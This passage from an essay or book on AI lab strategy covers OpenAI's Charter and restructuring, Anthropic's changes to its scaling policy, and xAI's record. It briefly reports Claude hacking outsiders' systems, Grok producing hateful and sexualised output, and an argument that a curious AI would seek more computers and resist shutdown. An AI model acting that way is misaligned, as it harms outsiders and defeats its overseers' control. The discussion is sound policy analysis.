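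Musk ended the talks that afternoon. He left the board in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI merge into his car company, Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and raised billions every year.

### The promise to stop

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI wrote in its new Charter that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

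OpenAI had written down in advance when it would stop, which none of the earlier builders had done. If every leading laboratory made the same promise and agreed on who was ahead, the others would stop and the leader would have time to be careful. Brockman had explained the motive to Musk in January 2018, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

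But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival deserves its help. It began as an alternative to Google, so it was unlikely to conclude that Google's laboratory was the careful one. Nobody can measure whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI, and a company sure of its own lead has no reason to ask. Keeping the promise would also mean giving up OpenAI's lead when it is most valuable. The next part of the Charter makes that even harder, because it says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that advocacy alone would not be enough.

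OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left it out of a new list of the company's commitments. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he later supported Anthropic's call for the companies to slow down. Cooperation of this kind might prove more useful than the original promise, since it does not require OpenAI to judge a rival worthy or hand over the lead. But it is also vaguer, because Altman did not specify what would trigger it or promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

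### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the arm a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, whose board stayed in control. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the Charter came before their financial interests. The company employed about 100 people and planned to develop technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to leave the question of how to earn a return until after it had built a safe AGI.

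That last plan changed within months. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft. OpenAI wrote then that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It released its own product, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

In November 2023 the non-profit board used its power under the structure to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. OpenAI had told investors in the purple boxes that the mission came before their money, but the board could not make the employees stay, and without them it would have controlled very little.

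In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, spent more than a year examining its plans. Under the agreement they accepted in October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. According to the *November update* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, the charitable mission came ahead of profit in everything the company did before 2025, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The non-profit can still appoint and remove directors.

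The protections that remain are stronger on paper than those of most companies. According to the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), on safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a product's release. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the head of that committee, must not also sit on the company's board.

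Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, though his return suggests that Weissman was right about the board's control.

The wording of the mission changed as well. In its 2016 and 2017 charity filings, reviewed by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and hoped to "help the world build safe AI technology". The 2024 filing has a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that it does not mention safety. A change of wording is weak evidence of what a company does, and the non-profit also gained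 a large stake from the restructuring. At the end of 2025, it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, 2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, though the restructuring was then only two months old.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024. He accused them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit and of enriching themselves. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers agreed that OpenAI had changed, but argued that nobody had promised it would stay a non-profit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he sued because he could not control the company.

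After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims as "untimely". Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

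So the verdict settles little about the founders' conduct, but the evidence is more informative. Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The emails show that he, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all took this worry seriously, and that each side worried mainly about the other gaining control. They also show that Musk had a for-profit company registered in September 2017 for OpenAI to move into, which weakens his complaint about the non-profit.

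Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In 2015 Altman had wanted the researchers' rewards to be unrelated to what they built, so that money would not affect their judgement. Brockman may well have made every decision on its merits, but a founder with such a large stake has a strong financial incentive to believe the company should keep going, which the original plan was meant to avoid. Altman has since given safety as a reason to delay selling shares to the public, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

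### Did OpenAI speed up the field?

The founding of OpenAI immediately raised researchers' pay. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and he proposed paying each of them an extra $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The bidding mostly moved talented people from one laboratory to another, but higher pay also draws more people into a field.

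OpenAI's bet on scale probably mattered more. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much language models would improve if researchers made them larger. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force without intelligence. OpenAI showed that it worked, first with GPT-2 in 2019 and then with the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. Without OpenAI, researchers might have taken longer to discover this, because the leading laboratory was sceptical of the method.

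The companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until ChatGPT came out in 2022. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. Like Compton in 1942, OpenAI mistakenly believed it was in a race, and releasing ChatGPT started a real one. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

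Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in April 2023. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) describes how Hassabis then moved researchers from their own projects into teams with a shared goal, and how Google's Gemini models overtook OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years. OpenAI's success had raised r1 in the break-even condition, and DeepMind, which had planned to slow down near the end, was now organising itself to catch up.

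There is also good evidence that others were close to building the technology without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, in 2017. That year, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He credited many groups with the advances that made large experiments possible. By 2021 Google had a conversational model of its own, and Anthropic's unreleased chatbot shows that a small company could build one too. OpenAI probably sped up the public release of such systems, and the investment that followed, more than it sped up the underlying science. It may have brought the commercial race forward by a year or two, but that is a guess.

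The rivalry that began in 2015 was between Californian investors and DeepMind, a London laboratory that one of them had tried to buy. China does not appear in Altman's 2015 email, and when Musk raised it two years later, OpenAI was already looking for reasons to become a for-profit. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, and competition with China, the usual reason for believing this, would have produced one eventually.

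OpenAI's defenders can point to real achievements. In 2017 its researchers and DeepMind's jointly published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, which became a standard tool for making models follow instructions. It also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Altman's main argument is for what he calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. He wrote in 2026 that OpenAI learned this from GPT-2, which it had been nervous about releasing but which turned out to be harmless. The public and governments did start to take AI much more seriously after ChatGPT, but its release also made later models arrive faster, which left them less time to adapt.

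The founders originally aimed to keep Google from controlling AGI alone, and so far they have succeeded. Whether that was a good trade depends on which danger one fears more. A second strong laboratory makes it less likely that one company will hold all the power, but the competition also makes it more likely that neither will have time to make its system safe. Altman and Musk feared a monopoly most, so they had reason to create a competitor. Hassabis wanted a single careful group in the lead, so he had reason to see that competitor as a disaster. Brockman's own rule was that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, which implies that Hassabis's worry should have come first.

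OpenAI did not remain the only counterweight for long. Some of the people who had joined OpenAI because they did not want to leave AGI to someone else later decided not to leave it to OpenAI either. Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left to found his own company in 2024.

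## Anthropic: leading in order to make others safer

Dario Amodei, who led the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he soon began to study AI's dangers too, and faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He spent several years at OpenAI and rose to lead its research.

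Dario Amodei was unusually cautious at OpenAI, according to a profile by The Information, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printouts. While OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share their research, he pushed for reviews of whether publishing it could be dangerous, and he kept much of his team's code private. Before anyone had trained GPT-3, his safety team worried that it might be AGI, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. GPT-3 fell far short of AGI. He also feared for years that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI.

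Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives, and founded Anthropic in 2021 to put safety first. Like OpenAI, it began partly as a counterweight to people its founders did not trust. But Amodei's case for building AGI is about how everyone builds it, whereas Altman's in 2015 was about who would build it first.

He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice." Whether a criminal can use a model to make a weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add. People are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers train it carefully, can see what it is doing, and hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company could therefore make the world safer than if it had never existed, partly by changing how its rivals build their models.

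### How the race to the top is meant to work

Amodei calls this the "race to the top". It starts when Anthropic adopts a precaution that its rivals lack. If the precaution is a technical method, Anthropic can publish it and other companies can use it. Amodei writes that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

If Anthropic is run to make other AI companies safer, it relies on its reputation, especially among the people it hires. Amodei says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes analyses of its models' risks and argues for regulation, which could reach companies that don't care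 what recruits think of them.

This should work best for precautions that are easy to copy or easy to see. A rival has much less reason to copy one that would delay it by months. Customers may pay for a reliable product, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Amodei's account of recruitment also rests on his own experience, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way.

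Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the plan. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Both effects change r1, the risk if a rival leads, in the break-even condition. Suppose again that the risk is 20% without Anthropic and 10% if Anthropic leads. If Anthropic's example lowers the risk from a rival's lead by three percentage points but the extra competition raises it by five, r1 is 22%. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if its chance of leading is greater than one in six. So if the extra competition does more harm than Anthropic's example does good, the plan works only if Anthropic has a good enough chance of winning, though Amodei says winning is not the point.

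### Frameworks that became law

The best evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment published by the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

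That is roughly what Amodei's theory predicts. One company volunteered, others imitated it, and legislators then made some of the practice compulsory. Another company might have published such a policy if Anthropic had not, so Anthropic can't claim all the credit. But in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, even the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' practices safer than they would otherwise have been.

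However, it is easier for other companies to copy a safety policy than to adopt its precautions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique from his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who described other companies' adoption of the policy's substance as "somewhat limited". Mowshowitz also summarises Anthropic's own review of the policy, which found that it had strengthened the company's safeguards and led OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks of their own. The review also found that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had moved slowly.

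Amodei's other evidence is a list of things Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost. He gave it in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints the exchange. Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. After worrying results in trials of whether its models could help people make biological weapons, it put very strict filters on them. Amodei also cited these decisions:

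- delaying a model called Mythos
- a clash with the Pentagon
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- supporting controls on exports
- contributing 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some precautions. It is weaker evidence for the race to the top, which also requires rivals to follow. On export controls, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was instead withdrawing its support.

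### What Anthropic said about leading

In its early years Anthropic treated being ahead as a danger. "Core Views on AI Safety", its March 2023 essay, said the company needed to study frontier models because some risks might appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods worked only on large ones. The essay called this "a difficult trade-off", since research meant to make AI safer could also bring dangerous systems into use sooner. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and began to release Claude only when "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

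Anthropic gave up a chance to be first by holding Claude back, but this did not prevent a race, because a rumour that Claude would be released led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT. A company that could release a powerful product at any time puts pressure on its rivals unless they can tell that it is waiting.

Some people heard a firmer promise in private. Ruben Bloom, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, says employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed something similar after talking to Amodei. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei that October, had a more precise understanding of the policy: Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only the second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

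Anthropic's releases in 2023 fitted that description. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. By April 2026 Mowshowitz considered its best models "very clearly the frontier". Later that year, according to Calvin, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place".

Some employees have replied that holding back was a priority at the time but never a policy. One recalls that it was quite clear, before they joined, that Anthropic might advance the state of the art. The 2023 essay is consistent with this, since it describes a decision about one model and does not rule out leading. Anthropic reportedly told investors that the companies with the best models might soon be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

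But several people separately remember hearing assurances and relied on them. Thomas says that talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more than the RSP in recruiting people who cared about safety, and he regrets any part he had in it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic must have known what people believed and didn't correct them.

Amodei maintains that the company's theory of change is the same as ever. Its aim may be the same, but its view of how to achieve it seems to have changed. He told Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. That may be a good reason to change course, but it came too late for people who had invested in Anthropic or joined it on the understanding that it would stay behind the frontier.

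### The promise to pause

The RSP offered a different reassurance by describing when Anthropic would stop. The first version defined AI Safety Levels, a series of capability levels with the precautions each required. For example, a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would need filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more dangerous models before it had the matching precautions.

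This promise was more practical than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which depended on OpenAI's opinion of a rival, because Anthropic only had to compare its own models with its own safeguards.

Anthropic always allowed itself an exception to its policy. The first version limited this to an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

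Its employees often talked as though the exception hardly mattered. A critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from hackers working for governments.

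Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, citing "a collective action problem" in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that the risk to the world depends on every developer, so one company's pause might not make anyone safer. If the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

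Anthropic had other reasons for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund explain that the old version gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the strictest security standards were not yet achievable. Thomas added that it had been extremely hard to define sensible thresholds years in advance. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

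The collective action problem is real, but it doesn't quite fit Anthropic's position. Under the second version, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold first. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now prepared to pass the thresholds first. When a leading company pauses, it slows the frontier as well as itself. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act.

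### What replaced the promise

Anthropic still promises to do some things regardless of what its rivals do. It will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on its models, including any internal-only models that might pose significant extra risks.

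Anthropic now presents the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry needs as recommendations. It promises to delay its own work only in certain situations involving models it calls highly capable. For now, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
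| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise about a lead resembles Hassabis's old plan, and like that plan it offers least protection in a close race.

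The promise about careful competitors suits an assurance game. But Anthropic requires strong evidence that every competitor is careful, so a single careless company is enough to free it from the promise. In the earlier example games, restraint was the better choice at much lower confidence. Anthropic may believe that its payoffs are different, but it doesn't explain in its policy why it needs so much more certainty. It also doesn't promise there to delay in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are less careful than others.

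Anthropic has also written the argument from replaceability into the policy, with some checks on its use. If it concludes that the industry's models are dangerous but justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, it has to describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals', what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

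Anthropic has since strengthened some of these checks. According to its record of changes, in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though this does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic set itself the target of making the system match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. In October 2026, the company itself judged that it had met this target almost three months early.

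### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to view it more favorably. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which by its own reasoning would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead, which they consider the best of the three. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

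They still have serious concerns. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable while defending a release would attract much less attention than a broken pledge to pause. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". If only collective action can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

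Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, and he thanked it for doing so. But he insists that it broke a promise people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He thinks Anthropic should now be described as "intending" rather than "committed". He said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but this pause was short and voluntary.

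Thomas thinks the new policy is better, but he partly agrees with this criticism. He wrote that many employees, including himself, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He said he felt something like grief for the original policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, suggested that Anthropic had used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit staff and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that governments would make them law.

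If Thomas's account is right, the broken promise still taught people that precise thresholds have flaws. He sees it as partly a success that Anthropic discovered this before anyone had written such thresholds into law. But nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if it had required a pause, because Anthropic withdrew it before that happened.

The change also shows how the race to the top could reverse. Many companies based their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its example to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute,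 thinks Anthropic always paid too little attention to the ordinary harm chatbots do now, and that it was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

### The critics of autumn 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public in a share sale that raised over $81 billion, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, while it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the center led the effort and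 that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

The signatories disagree about AI. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they included Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI development. Several run AI companies, and one co-founded xAI. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not of what they want it to do.

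The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. Anthropic announced version 3.0 and gave its reasons. But in an earlier revision, in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It called the change minor and recorded it in a changelog that few people read.

The charge about regulation mainly concerns a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, as saying that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into a bill but did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. This is a problem for the race-to-the-top argument, since the state laws are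 among the race's main achievements.

Amodei's list of sacrifices was a response to nine criticisms from Calvin. Four were about the scale of Anthropic's business, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call that autumn to slow the field down. Calvin also objected to version 3.0 and to a weaker policy that Anthropic had written to comply with the law. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

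He conceded more on the other three, which were the draft bill, the comment about second place and a letter to Congress. Anthropic had written that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that claim. Amodei took responsibility and said all three could have been handled better. He also welcomed the scrutiny, writing that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

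The letter matters more than the other two because the race to the top relies on Anthropic giving the public honest analyses of risk, and its first explanation to Congress was too favourable to itself. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, which suggests how this can happen without bad faith. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned that September, complained that staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

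Holly Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, speaks for people who oppose building superintelligence at all. She singles out Anthropic because it has popularised the idea that someone can build superintelligence safely, though nobody yet knows whether that is true. In her view, a careful company does harm that a careless one does not, because it makes the enterprise look respectable and so weakens opposition to it. Glover made the same point about the scientist who lends his reputation to a weapons laboratory.

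### Is there anything better it could do?

Amodei thinks a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Karnofsky has said that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required, but that this will doesn't exist. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on LessWrong, replied that the leading companies help create political will, and that more people would believe a pause was possible and desirable if Amodei said so publicly.

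In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. Elsewhere, Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

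This seems to me the strongest criticism of Anthropic's conduct before 2026, because it starts from most of the company's own premises. A company that builds only because others won't stop should want them to be able to stop and should say so publicly. Amodei moved in this direction in the autumn of 2026, when he called for governments and companies to slow frontier AI development together, though he still rejects a full pause.

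CA23 doubts that Anthropic is following the plan it describes. CA23 thinks the company's behaviour suggests that it is racing to build the most capable AI it can control. On this view, Anthropic would then pause to use its lead for safety research, and afterwards use the AI to gamble on a single decisive act that would secure the world's future. Amodei denies that he is racing to build safe AI first, but the promise to delay while in the lead is consistent with the pause CA23 expects.

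CA23 also presents the case for such a strategy: few other plans for lasting safety are laid out so fully, commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic's models misbehave less in everyday use than OpenAI's. The main practical objection is that Anthropic will probably lead by less than a month. If so, its promise to delay when it is ahead would allow only a few weeks of safety work.

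Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks impressive if making AI safe mainly takes competence and good intentions, but things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to assume the problem might be that hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary, and to "sound the alarm" if it found its methods could not work. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Critics complain that Anthropic has never specified what evidence would persuade it of this. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable.

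## xAI, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero: three kinds of alternative

Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio have all warned that AI could end in catastrophe, and each has started a laboratory since 2023. They disagree about what is wrong with the existing ones. Musk distrusted the people in charge, so his company, xAI, builds much the same thing as its rivals, with what he says are better intentions. Sutskever wanted to escape commercial pressure, so he founded Safe Superintelligence, which would sell nothing until it reached its goal. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks the companies are building the wrong kind of system, and his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build a different kind.

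### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Musk and Bengio both signed, but no leading company paused.

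Musk announced xAI that July, but he had registered it in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. Founding the company and signing the letter are consistent, even if they look hypocritical, because a player in an assurance game can sincerely want everyone to stop and still build if the others won't. But the pause would also have suited him. It covered only models stronger than GPT-4, and xAI had no model, so he could have spent the six months hiring people and buying chips while his rivals waited. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he would have stopped if he had been ahead.

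At the launch, Musk gave a version of the case for building. He said AGI seemed to be coming, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator could do little to influence the outcome (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). But he had taken a third course four months earlier by signing the letter. He was also one of the richest people in the world and owned Twitter, so he could have been a formidable opponent of the technology.

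Musk's other reason for starting xAI was that nobody should want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". That fear was reasonable when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. But by July 2023, when he announced xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all competing. One more competitor did little to prevent a monopoly, though it could still make the others hurry. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in about four months, which showed its rivals how fast a newcomer could catch up.

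Building AI did give Musk's support for regulation some extra weight. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

Musk's safety plan was to make an AI that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He had argued that spring that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because we are an interesting part of it. This is a weak basis for safety. Biologists find mice interesting but often kill them in experiments. A system that wanted to learn as much as possible would also have reasons to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off. Even if curiosity protected us, someone would still have to work out how to train it into a model and check that it was there.

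### What xAI did with its intentions

Since xAI has no distinctive structure or method, its claim to be a careful developer depends on its conduct, and its record is poor. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler. The company released a stronger model, Grok 4, the next day, without publishing any safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a short account of its testing in August.

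That month xAI also published its final safety framework, after missing its own May deadline. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

These failures were much less serious than the extinction Musk warned about, but xAI could have prevented them simply by testing its changes before releasing them. A company that skips tests that would delay a release by a few weeks is unlikely to accept a much longer delay to prevent a catastrophe.

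xAI's legal form offers no safeguard either. Musk set it up as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In February 2026 he merged xAI into SpaceX, which he controls. Sutskever and Greg Brockman had objected in 2017 to giving him that kind of control over AGI.

### Safe Superintelligence

In July 2023, OpenAI put Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge of a team that would learn to control superintelligent AI, the problem that later made Sutskever leave. The two wrote that nobody yet knew how to do it. That November, Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman, and soon regretted it. He and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had come second to products.

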